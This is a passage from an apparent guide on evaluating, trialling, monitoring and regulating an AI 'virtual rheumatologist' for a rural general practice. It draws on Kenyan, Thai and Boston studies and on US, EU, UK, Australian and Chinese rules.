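The Thai programme later produced better evidence, because it compared the AI with the specialists who would otherwise have read the photographs, and whose answers could take up to 10 weeks under the old system. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The AI detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists 84.8%, with almost the same specificity. However, Google helped to fund the study, and specialists checked every photograph as a precaution. Reading one kind of image is also a far narrower task than advising on lupus.

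Results for general advice are less encouraging. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), health workers at two Nigerian outpatient clinics wrote care plans and could revise them after reading a language model's comments. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Advice that makes a plan look better to someone reading the notes may therefore make little difference to the patient.

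The argument also depends on what "no specialist" means. The invented practice can still send an eConsult, or refer the patient and wait. The benefit of a virtual specialist depends on which of these it replaces. Let N be the number of questions that no specialist would otherwise have answered, and D the number of human eConsults that the system displaces. Let G, V and H be the shares of plans that are right when the GP works alone, uses the virtual specialist or uses a human eConsult. Then:

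extra right plans = N × (V − G) − D × (H − V)

At Ontario's average of 13 eConsults per clinician, the two doctors would send 26 a year, and the other 494 of their 520 questions would not reach a specialist. Suppose G is 70%, V is 80% and H is 90%. Even if the system replaced all 26 eConsults, the practice would gain about 49 right plans on the other questions and lose about 3 on the eConsults, so the argument for using it would be strong.

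Less favourable assumptions can reverse the result. Many of the 494 questions may be easy ones that the GPs already handle well, so the system might improve those plans by only one percentage point, or about 5 plans. The 26 eConsults are probably the questions that worried the doctors most. If a mistake in one of them did five times as much harm as a mistake in one of the others, losing 2.6 right plans would outweigh gaining 5. The practice can avoid this loss by continuing to send those 26 questions to a human. If later tests show that the system does better than the eConsult specialists, as the Thai system did at reading photographs, replacing eConsults with the system would become an advantage.

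A telehealth service is another alternative. *The Virtual Rural Generalist Service* (Nott, Wingfield and colleagues, 2024) describes one in western New South Wales, a region of about 279,000 people where planners expect 41 of 49 communities to have no GP by the end of the decade. Doctors work by video in rural hospitals that have no doctor available, doing ward rounds, admitting patients and ordering drugs through the shared electronic record. The service recruits doctors trained for rural work and requires them to spend at least 25% of their time in the region in person. They review one another's work and discuss deaths and complications every month.

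The video doctors still depend on nurses to examine patients, and the nurses' skill and confidence vary, so the service set up a team to train them. A virtual specialist also depends on whoever examines the patient, but it cannot watch and correct the examination unless someone builds in that ability. Nott and colleagues report that the service is cost-effective and that local people regard its care as equivalent to that of visiting GPs, though several of these researchers work for the health district that runs the service.

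This service mainly fills gaps left by missing GPs, so it would not replace a rheumatologist. Its main use to the invented practice is as a model for adding remote help without removing local care. Its planners designed it to support local doctors, and towns with a stable medical workforce have not needed it. A health authority could buy virtual specialists to support local care in the same way. But it could also treat the software as a reason to close an eConsult service or stop a rheumatologist's visits. Patients would then lose access to a human specialist, even though supporters argue for the software on the assumption that patients have no such access. The lead should record how many eConsults and visiting clinics the practice uses now and ask the authority to commit in writing to keeping them. A sharp fall in either, without evidence that the AI's answers are as good as the specialists',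 would mean the system is displacing specialists.

### Whether rural patients get the less tested care

Rural patients might have a complaint even if the system helps them on average. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care*, a 2026 review, notes that developers built and validated most models in cities with large medical centres. Rural patients may get software that nobody has tested on people like them, with no local specialist to notice its mistakes, while city patients can still see a specialist. Lillis and Yogarajan, who want AI in general practice, warn that poorly trained models can reinforce bias against Māori, Pacific and rural people.

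The counterargument is that waiting for rural trials is also unfair. Rural patients already depend on GPs working outside their fields and on referrals that take weeks, and few researchers have tested those arrangements either. Banning virtual specialists until every rural trial is complete might deny rural patients years of better advice, while city patients would lose little.

This reply is persuasive when the system adds to existing care, but it doesn't justify replacing that care or excuse developers from testing their products where they sell them. It becomes less convincing each year a developer sells to rural practices without publishing rural results. Patients should know when software has shaped their GP's advice and should still be able to ask for a human specialist, even if that means a wait.

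Rural trials are also practical. The Chinese trial mentioned above ran for six months in 40 village clinics and tested whether quick blood tests and related measures could guide antibiotic prescribing. Developers could test a virtual specialist in a similar way, with some practices using it and others continuing as before.

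## Trying the system out and watching it afterwards

Tests on old questions and invented patients miss some faults, which appear only when the practice's own doctors ask the virtual rheumatologist about their own patients on a busy day. A cautious practice therefore introduces the system gradually. It first runs the system with the answers hidden from its doctors, then lets them use the answers while a specialist reviews each one. Finally, it ends the review of every answer but keeps agreed grounds for stopping use of the system.

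### Silent running

In silent running, or shadow mode, the system answers questions about real patients but the treating doctor cannot see the answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this as testing AI in its intended setting without affecting patient care, and notes that it has received less attention than other kinds of evaluation. In the invented practice, the GPs would type in their questions and then decide as they do now, sending an eConsult when they need one. An outside rheumatologist would later compare the stored answers with the patients' records.

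Three months would give about 130 questions. These would show how long replies take, how often the system declines to answer, whether the link to the patient record works, and some of the system's mistakes. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that ran an AI on chest X-rays in this way. The team used the results to adjust the settings and to prepare a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to use. Three months would probably be too short to reveal rare harm. If the rheumatologist found no seriously harmful answer among the 130, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, or 12 such answers a year.

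Silent running cannot show what a GP would do with the advice or, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, directly establish whether a system saves doctors time. The questions GPs enter may also differ from those they would ask in real use, because a busy GP has little reason to describe a patient fully for an answer they will not see, or to ask the extra questions that instant answers would prompt.

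Hiding an AI tool's advice during a trial can also keep clinicians from seeing warnings. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda Health gave its tool, AI Consult, to about half its clinicians in early 2025 and ran it silently for the rest. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician in the silent group and later died. The tool had produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them.

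About 40% of visits in the silent group ended with a red alert outstanding, so a red alert alone did not distinguish this patient, and nobody could have read every alert in time. It would therefore be unfair to say that Penda ignored an obvious signal. But the invented practice has only ten questions a week, so someone other than the treating doctor could read each hidden answer the same day and speak up about any urgent danger. The lead should record each time the reader speaks up, because the patient's later course no longer shows what the GP would have done alone.

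The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* quotes the leader of an international project on silent trials, who wants these trials to become mandatory. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is no formal guidance yet on how to run one. The practice has to decide for itself how long the trial runs and who compares the answers.

### Limited use, with every answer reviewed

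Once GPs can see the advice, the practice can find out whether they follow, misread or ignore it. The lead might begin with one kind of question, such as which blood tests to order, and have a rheumatologist review every answer. Reviewing 130 answers would take about 33 hours and cost $6,500 at Ontario's median time and price for an eConsult. For steps that are hard to undo, such as starting steroids, the rheumatologist has to review the answer before the GP acts.

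This stage can't show how doctors behave when nobody is checking. A GP who knows that a rheumatologist will read the AI's answer later may examine it less carefully, or may take more care than usual to avoid looking foolish. Internal reviewers can also be too lenient. Penda's quality team audited 100 visits with the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe responses in the 99 it could assess, yet the later Kenyan safety review found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. At that rate, finding none in 99 visits would be very unlikely, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards or saw different kinds of cases.

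A Boston clinic supervised an AI much more closely. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) analysed 98 patients who typed their symptoms to Google's AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE questions patients itself, so it is not a virtual specialist. A physician watched every conversation live, with instructions to stop it if anyone seemed in immediate danger, if the patient became very distressed or asked to end it, or if the conversation could lead to clinical harm. No physician had to stop a conversation.

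The absence of safety stops in 98 conversations supports only a narrow claim, since the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. Clinic staff had also ruled out emergencies beforehand, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The supervisors corrected some errors without stopping the chat, and a clinic that removed them would lose those corrections. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the version published in The Lancet, reports one hallucination (a false statement by the AI) and clinical clarifications in five cases.

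The stopping rules could also miss harm that was not visible during the conversation. One clinician reported that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE mentioned lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possible diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses left out the final diagnosis in 10 of the 98 cases, and a supervisor watching the chat might have had no reason to suspect the omission. The study is good evidence that AMIE can question selected patients while a doctor watches, but it does not show that the doctor is unnecessary.

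### Wider use, with grounds for stopping

The lead should write down the grounds for stopping before the practice comes to depend on the system, because one bad case is easy to explain away afterwards. In Boston, the researchers paused after the first ten patients and reviewed all the data before recruiting more. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial.

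A practice with two doctors could agree to stop if:

- the advice contributes to serious harm, or would have done so if a GP had not caught the error by luck;
- the same serious omission occurs twice;
- the developer changes the system without notice;
- the outside rheumatologist is no longer available to review answers.

These are all single events that somebody can recognise. The practice asks too few questions to base its decision on a change in the error rate. Either doctor should be able to switch the system off without the developer's consent, and the plan should name who then takes over any unanswered questions.

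Heavier use reveals problems that a small trial misses. At Penda, AI Consult slowed down badly as more clinicians used it at once. Staff discovered this only by sitting with clinicians during visits, and engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. When the rollout began, 35–40% of visits also ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. After Penda coached its clinicians and showed each one how they compared with their colleagues, the share fell to 20% among those who had the tool.

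Early results can therefore understate how useful a system will become. In Penda's first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower among clinicians with the tool, a difference that chance could explain. Over the following seven weeks, they were 12.7% lower. But the improvement also depended on managers, data staff and a trained colleague at each clinic, and a two-doctor practice is unlikely to have any of these.

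### Two large studies in Kenya

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits at 15 clinics during the rollout, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, and also fewer in diagnosis and treatment. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain that difference, and about 60% of patients did not respond. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, funded the study and selected the panel.

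A randomised trial of nearly the same tool followed almost immediately. In the trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They assigned clinicians rather than patients (cluster randomisation) because a clinician who learned something from the tool would also use it with patients seen without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Unlike in the earlier rollout, clinicians received no extra incentives to follow the advice.

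Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits and rated the work of clinicians with AI Consult more highly than that of clinicians without it. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis (the number of visits with an appropriate diagnosis divided by the number with an inappropriate one) were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The panel also reviewed 1,000 responses that carried red alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

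The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range was 45% lower to 8% higher.

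The 23% needs careful interpretation because the adjustment reverses the direction of the result. The two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients treated with AI Consult and 8.6% of the others. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it does not establish that patients benefited.

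Individual patients may well have done so. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, a report by NPR, describes a four-month-old boy whom a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought had a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have missed it. A case like this matters a great deal, but it would hardly change a failure rate calculated from thousands of patients with coughs and fevers, most of whom recover whatever the clinician does.

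### Why a trial would need 139,000 people

Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment failures are so rare in primary care. A standard formula shows why the number is so large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial needs roughly:

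patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, because the sample size calculation divides by the square of that difference. The researchers planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which takes about 2,300 patients per group. They also allowed for 10% of patients dropping out and for similarities between patients of the same clinician, which raises the total to about 7,700. With the same allowances, a trial would need about 43,000 patients to detect a relative fall of 23%, and roughly 139,000 to detect one of 13%. Mateen did not specify the difference he meant, but a 13% fall would be worth having for a tool that costs four cents per patient.

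The trial's results make a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. There were 33 serious adverse events during the trial, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The researchers caution that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm.

The trial is also only indirect evidence on the rural practice's question. The clinics were in and around Nairobi, and their clinical officers had a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda already audited their work regularly, which may have left less room for improvement. An experienced rural GP might gain less from reminders about ordinary care, but more from advice on a disease they rarely see. AI Consult checks a clinician's work across all of primary care, so the trial provides little evidence about a virtual rheumatologist's advice on lupus.

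### What one practice can count

At 520 questions a year, the invented practice would take 267 years to ask 139,000, so its own records will not show whether patients do better with the system. It is difficult even to tell from them whether the system is dangerous. If 1% of the advice is seriously harmful, the practice should expect about 5 cases a year, and if 2% is, about 10, but chance could make either number higher or lower.

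| | Harmful advice in 1% of answers | Harmful advice in 2% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| One practice, 520 questions | 5 cases, usually between 1 and 10 | 10 cases, usually between 5 and 17 |
| 50 practices, 26,000 questions | 260 cases, usually between 228 and 292 | 520 cases, usually between 475 and 565 |

Seven cases in a year would fit a true rate of either 1% or 2%. If the lead raises the alarm at eight cases, the chance of a false alarm in any year is still about 16% at a true rate of 1%, and the chance of missing a true rate of 2% is about 19%.

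Fifty practices that pool their counts can easily tell the two rates apart. They might need less than a year, since in an average month they would expect about 22 cases at the lower rate and 43 at the higher. A health authority, a professional college or the developer could run the pool. The developer already has the data but also has a reason to interpret doubtful cases in its own favour, so the practices should be able to see the counts.

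Pooling can hide a problem at one practice. If the rate were 5% at a practice with many tick-borne infections and 1% at the other 49, the pooled total would be about 281 cases, which is within the usual range for a rate of 1%. That practice would have 26 cases instead of 5, and if its doctors recognised them as errors, they would almost certainly notice the increase. The pooled results should therefore include each practice's count as well as the total.

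### Omissions that nobody reports

All these calculations assume that the practice learns of every harmful answer. It will learn of some quickly. For example, if the system recommends too high a dose, the pharmacist may call the practice, or the patient may come back with side effects.

An omission is seldom discovered this way. Suppose the system correctly suspects lupus in the woman with swollen finger joints but leaves out the urine test, and the GP does not notice. Five months later she goes to a city hospital with swollen legs, and the doctors find that lupus has damaged her kidneys. They don't know that her GP consulted an AI. The GP remembers that the system was right about lupus, and kidney damage is a known complication. So nobody sees a reason to file a report, although the urine test might have led to treatment months earlier.

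Penda's figures suggest how large the gap between errors and reports can be. Korom and colleagues' results imply that their physicians found a meaningful treatment error in about half of all visits. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports over the same rollout of nearly 40,000 visits. Most of the errors were probably too minor to report, and physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. Still, a clinic that relied on reports would have known of very few of its errors.

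In three of the 12 reports, the clinician had the tool, but it failed to suggest a safer course. One patient received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, a clinician missed another patient's positive test for a stomach infection, and a child was wrongly diagnosed with a peptic ulcer. Korom and colleagues classify these as failures to prevent harm, and conclude that the tool's advice did not actively cause harm in any reported case. The distinction is fair for a tool that only checks a clinician's own plan. A GP who asks a virtual rheumatologist what to do relies on it for the whole plan, so the practice should count a missing step as an error in the advice.

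Reassuring output needs checking for the same reason. The physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where AI Consult's final response on treatment was green, meaning that it flagged no concerns. Patient satisfaction is also a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Patients at Penda who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had come hoping for medicine.

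Under-reporting would matter less in a pool of 50 practices if it were constant. If practices noticed one in five harmful answers, they would count about 52 cases a year when 1% of answers were harmful and 104 when 2% were, so they could still detect the difference. But a system that made fewer obvious errors and more omissions might give twice as many harmful answers while practices noticed only one in ten, and the count would stay at about 52.

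The remedy is to check a random sample of answers, including those that caused no complaint. If each of the 50 practices sent a random tenth of its answers to an outside rheumatologist, the reviewers would expect to find a total of about 26 seriously harmful answers a year if 1% of all answers were seriously harmful, and about 52 if 2% were. High-stakes answers would still need a separate review to protect individual patients, but that review cannot measure the overall rate. A supervising AI like the one planned for ADVOCATE might eventually read every answer, though people would still have to check for errors it missed.

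### What to log for each answer

A reviewer can judge an old answer only if the practice has kept enough information about it. Penda's managers could see the inputs, the tool's responses and the final patient record for more than 8,000 responses a day. In one case, an infant who later died came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. But Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged alerts, so nobody can tell whether the clinician saw them.

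| What to log | What it lets the practice find out |
|---|---|
| Input: the exact question and the parts of the record that the system received | Whether the system had the decisive fact |
| Version: the model, its instructions, its reference documents and the date | Whether errors began with a particular change |
| Advice: the full text, including warnings and refusals, and whether the GP opened it | What the advice left out, and whether anyone read it |
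| The GP's prior view | Whether the advice changed the decision, for better or worse |
| Action: what the GP did, with a reason for rejecting any advice | Whether harmful advice reached the patient |
| Outcome: later results, diagnoses and hospital admissions | Whether the decision proved right |

Software can record the input, version and advice automatically. The outcome takes the most work to record because it arrives last and often comes from outside the practice. When a hospital letter reports a serious new diagnosis, staff can search the log for questions about that patient from the previous year. For each answer that ruled out lupus, the practice can set reminders to check on the patient after six and twelve months. These checks would give the practice its best chance of connecting the woman's kidney damage with the missing urine test.

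### When the underlying model changes

A virtual specialist can change without looking any different to the GP. The developer may replace the language model, edit its instructions or update its reference documents. AI Consult can run on any general-purpose model, so Penda can switch to a newer or cheaper one. In the Boston study, the researchers changed AMIE's underlying model after 50 conversations because replies had become slow. They expected performance to drop only minimally. There were no safety stops, but with about 50 patients on each model, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% for either one.

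The Kenyan researchers describe their trial as a benchmark for its time, because its results apply to one version of the model. Newer versions will often be better, but a version with fewer errors can still make new ones. Suppose the old version gets 15 of 500 saved questions wrong and the new one gets 10 wrong, but 6 of those 10 are questions the old version got right. The practice's doctors may have learned to watch for the old mistakes, and they will not be expecting the new ones.

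After a change, the lead should therefore run the saved questions, including the hard cases, through the new version and read every answer that differs in substance. If the new version starts leaving out a urine test for suspected lupus, the practice should not use it for that condition until the developer has fixed the fault. If many answers differ, the practice should return to silent running for a few weeks.

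Frequent changes also make monitoring harder. With three versions a year, the invented practice would put only about 173 questions to each. If 1% of answers were seriously harmful, it would expect roughly two such answers per version, and at 2% it would expect three or four. Practices that pool their results have to count each version separately, or a good version's results will hide a bad version's. Before signing a contract, the lead should ask the developer to announce every change in advance, let the practice test each new version before it goes live, and keep the old one available in case the new one fails.

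## What regulators check and what they leave to the practice

A supplier might tell the hypothetical practice that its virtual rheumatologist is "FDA cleared", "CE marked" or "not a medical device". Each phrase has a precise legal meaning, but none means that an authority has tested the system on rural patients.

Regulators start from the intended use, which is the patients, users and purpose the maker declares the system fit for. A language model sold for drafting letters is office software, but the same model may be a medical device if the company sells it for diagnosing lupus. An authorization covers only the declared use. If the maker declared that rheumatologists would use the system to choose drugs for patients known to have lupus, the authorization does not cover a GP who asks it whether a patient has lupus.

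### When advice is not a device in the United States

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the Food and Drug Administration applies that law. The guidance isn't binding, but the law is. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

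1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
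4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

The first condition could unintentionally make a virtual rheumatologist a regulated device. A GP's typed description of a rash is medical information, but software that interprets a photograph of the rash is a device. Single laboratory results meet the condition, but measurements repeated at short intervals can count as a pattern, which does not. Under FDA policy, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry is not a device, but software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a day's series of blood tests is regulated as one.

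Under the third condition, software should offer options rather than issue a directive. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that FDA relaxed this condition in January. FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA calls this policy enforcement discretion. DLA Piper (2026) notes that FDA can withdraw it for a product or a whole category. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) adds that FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

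FDA's tolerance also depends on urgency. It covers software that recommends a care pathway for long-standing back pain, but not for acute back pain after an injury. The agency also considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A virtual rheumatologist sold for non-urgent questions could therefore be a non-device, yet a GP might still ask it about an urgent case, such as a farmer with four days of fever. The practice's list of accepted questions should exclude anything that the maker's declared use excludes.

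### What a GP must be able to review

FDA recommends that the maker meet the fourth condition by naming the intended users and patients, identifying the inputs, and describing in plain language how it developed and tested the software. The description should be detailed enough for a doctor to judge whether the test patients resemble their own. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient, such as a missing test result. The maker still needs to explain the basis of the advice even if it keeps some details secret for commercial reasons.

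Two of FDA's examples show how much detail it expects software to give the doctor. In one, software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It can be a non-device because the doctor receives the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, and the names of the studies that best match the patient. In the other, software ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but FDA regards it as a device because it does not supply the full reports or identify the closest studies. A large training set does not make up for missing information. In a third example, software trained on 100,000 mammography cases is a device because the doctor cannot tell exactly which inputs it uses, which of them drove the recommendation, or whether the developer tested it on separate data.

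The condition depends on what the maker intends, and FDA's examples assume a professional with enough time and training to understand the sources. A GP consults a virtual rheumatologist because they lack some of that training. But FDA expects the intended user to be able to understand the explanation, so a GP should not need a rheumatologist to interpret the explanation from a product made for GPs. FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but it does not require every developer to show that GPs can spot bad advice.

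### Applying the conditions to a twin and to a system that cites sources

If a digital twin that copies one specialist's tacit judgement answers only yes or no, the case for not treating it as a medical device is weak. Answering "yes" to lupus is a specific diagnosis, so the twin would depend on FDA's tolerance for single recommendations. It is hard to argue that this tolerance covers Emory's GLP-1 twin, because Collins says that another doctor might reasonably decide differently.

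The twin's sources are another difficulty, because FDA expects information to come from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed studies, guidelines and textbooks. One doctor's decisions about 200 invented patients don't obviously qualify. The agency also expects the inputs to include everything material, but a developer cannot confirm this for cues the expert never mentioned. However, FDA lists expert panels and statistical modelling among the approaches a maker might describe, so it does not rule out software built from experts' judgement.

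A twin's regulatory position could improve if it listed several options and showed how much each fact about the patient counted. If the underlying model is a simple equation, a GP could inspect its logic more completely than that of any language model. But this would show the GP how the twin weighed the facts without explaining why the expert weighs them that way. It is unsettled whether seeing the weights alone counts as reviewing the basis of the recommendation.

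The case for a retrieval system is stronger if it gives several options, opens the guideline passage behind each one, and shows which of the patient's facts match it. This is close to the cancer example. But a language model can produce a recommendation from its training and attach a plausible citation. The GP can then check whether the passage supports the advice, but not whether the model relied on it. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* observes that FDA's approach depends on what a tool is used for, not how it works. That fits the first three conditions better than the fourth, under which the maker should describe the method and its logic. How much explanation is enough for a language model remains open.

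Supporters of lighter rules have a reasonable case. A GP can already search the medical literature without FDA's permission, and software that finds and explains the right passage may be safer than a hurried search. Covington reports that critics of FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the agency had added conditions Congress never wrote. The case for lighter rules is weaker when the GP cannot judge the passage the software finds.

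### What FDA status tells a practice

A developer usually decides for itself whether its product meets the four conditions. If the developer concludes that the product is not a device, FDA does not review it before sale, and the practice has no FDA decision to look up. The legal status "not a medical device" is therefore no evidence that the product's advice is safe.

Software that fails the conditions generally needs authorization unless FDA exempts it or chooses not to enforce the rules. This includes software that treats patients on its own, like the agents ADVOCATE's teams are to submit for authorization. In the most common route, called clearance, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The evidence required varies. For example, FDA cleared Updoc's insulin software without clinical testing. FDA can also approve a plan for later changes,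 which the maker can then make without a new application. A practice should therefore ask which version FDA reviewed and what the plan allows.

JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices on 7 January. The guidance on decision support issued three weeks later still refers developers to an international document with the same title as the withdrawn one. Makers of regulated devices still have to support their claims, but a practice has less official material to compare their evidence with.

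### Stricter classes in Europe, but later AI duties

European Union device law has no matching exemption for advice that a doctor can review. *Qualification and classification of medical devices*, from Ireland's regulator, the HPRA, explains that software can be a device if it has a medical purpose, and that devices are classed by risk from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). The EU's software guidance excludes programs that only store or search for information, so a plain guideline library may not count as a device, but a system that applies the guideline to a particular patient probably will.

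The classification rule quoted by the Johner Institute puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The software moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A missed case of lupus can permanently damage the kidneys, so a strict reading would put the virtual rheumatologist in class III. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the maker's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark. The same software might therefore reach an American practice without outside review but need a full assessment in Europe.

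The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a medical AI product is high-risk if device law covers it and requires a third party to assess it. According to the MDCG (2025), the group of national authorities that interprets device law, this includes software in class IIa or above but excludes ordinary class I software and devices that a hospital makes for its own use. The exemption for in-house devices doesn't allow the hospital to transfer them to another legal entity, so a rural practice can't simply borrow one.

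The high-risk duties, which include managing risks, controlling the quality of training data, keeping automatic logs and designing the system so that people can oversee it, do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems on the Act's separate list of sensitive uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients, the duties start on 2 December 2027. The postponement also covers "deployers", such as a practice that uses the system, which will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. Device law already applies in full, and European practices already have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI.

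If a maker has lawfully sold a type of system before August 2028, it can keep selling it under the old rules unless it significantly changes the design. Replacing the language model would probably count as a significant change, so a maker might keep an outdated model in service to avoid a new assessment. The practice should ask whether the maker is relying on this exception. Systems intended for public authorities must comply with the new rules by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

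The duties could also shrink before they take effect. The European Union has given the Commission power to limit those that device law already covers to an equivalent standard. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal, from December 2025, to make device law the main framework for medical AI. Removing duplicated paperwork need not make patients less safe if device assessors check for faults particular to AI, such as failures on unfamiliar kinds of patients.

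### The United Kingdom, Australia and China

Great Britain still classifies medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older European rules. Much advisory software falls into class I, so its maker declares that the software complies and registers it without an outside assessment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency said in 2022 that it intended to move more software into higher classes. In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0160 also requires organisations that introduce health software to name a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. This is the closest thing to a check on the individual practice, but the practice carries it out itself.

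Australia has exempted some decision-support software from its register of therapeutic goods since 2021. To qualify, the software must not analyse images or signals from other devices, and it must only support a health professional's decisions, not replace their judgement. Unlike an American non-device, exempt software remains a medical device, so the maker must still meet basic safety and performance requirements, and the Therapeutic Goods Administration can act against it if problems emerge. But the agency does not assess the software before sale, so an Australian practice may have no more independent evidence than an American one.

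In November 2025, China's National Health Commission and other agencies issued an "AI + healthcare" policy that aims to provide AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment in almost all primary care institutions by 2030. The policy could bring specialist knowledge to village doctors who have never had it. However, the target measures coverage rather than use, and the clinics in Pinggu rarely used Brilliant Doctor even though they had it installed.

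Chinese rules restrict AI more tightly in prescribing. The 2022 rules on online consultations forbid software from replacing the doctor, require the treating doctor to write the prescription, and ban prescriptions that AI generates automatically. A doctor may still read an AI's suggestion before deciding, but the rules can't ensure that the doctor thinks about it before signing.

China's device rules may also not cover text-based advisers. Under 2021 guidance from the National Medical Products Administration, AI software that analyses a scan is a device, but software that processes only information such as patients' complaints and the written conclusions of test reports is not. This resembles the first American condition and has the same weakness, because bad advice based on a written report can harm a patient as much as a misread scan.

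### What the practice has to establish itself

To establish the product's legal status, the lead should first ask the supplier for the authorization or certificate, including the full statement of intended use. If the supplier claims that the product is not a regulated device, the lead should ask for its reasons in writing. An American supplier that relies on the four conditions should also be able to provide the explanations the FDA recommends. None of the regulators described here checks the following matters for an individual practice, so the lead needs further documents to investigate them.

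| What no regulator verifies for the practice | What to ask the supplier for |
|---|---|
| The system works on this practice's patients | Test results by site and type of patient, including rural patients, with the source of the right answers |
| These GPs can recognise bad advice | Usability studies with GPs, including how often they caught wrong advice and omissions |
| The practice can carry out the advice | A list of the tests, drugs and follow-up that the system assumes are available, and of the questions it should not answer |
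| Today's version is as safe as the one tested | The version number behind each result, a history of changes, and a commitment to announce new ones |
| Someone will notice harm to its patients | The supplier's monitoring plan, known faults, and reports of harm from other practices |

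## Who answers when a patient is harmed

Suppose the farmer from the tick-season case comes to the invented practice on a Friday evening. The GP on duty is a locum who trained in a city where doctors rarely see ehrlichiosis. The virtual rheumatologist gives lupus as the probable diagnosis. A model fitted to one rheumatologist's judgements produces that answer, and a general-purpose language model puts it into prose. The GP rings the regional hospital, cannot reach a specialist, and starts the farmer on prednisone, a steroid, without an antibiotic. Five days later the farmer is in intensive care. She survives, but her kidneys do not recover, and her losses come to $3 million.

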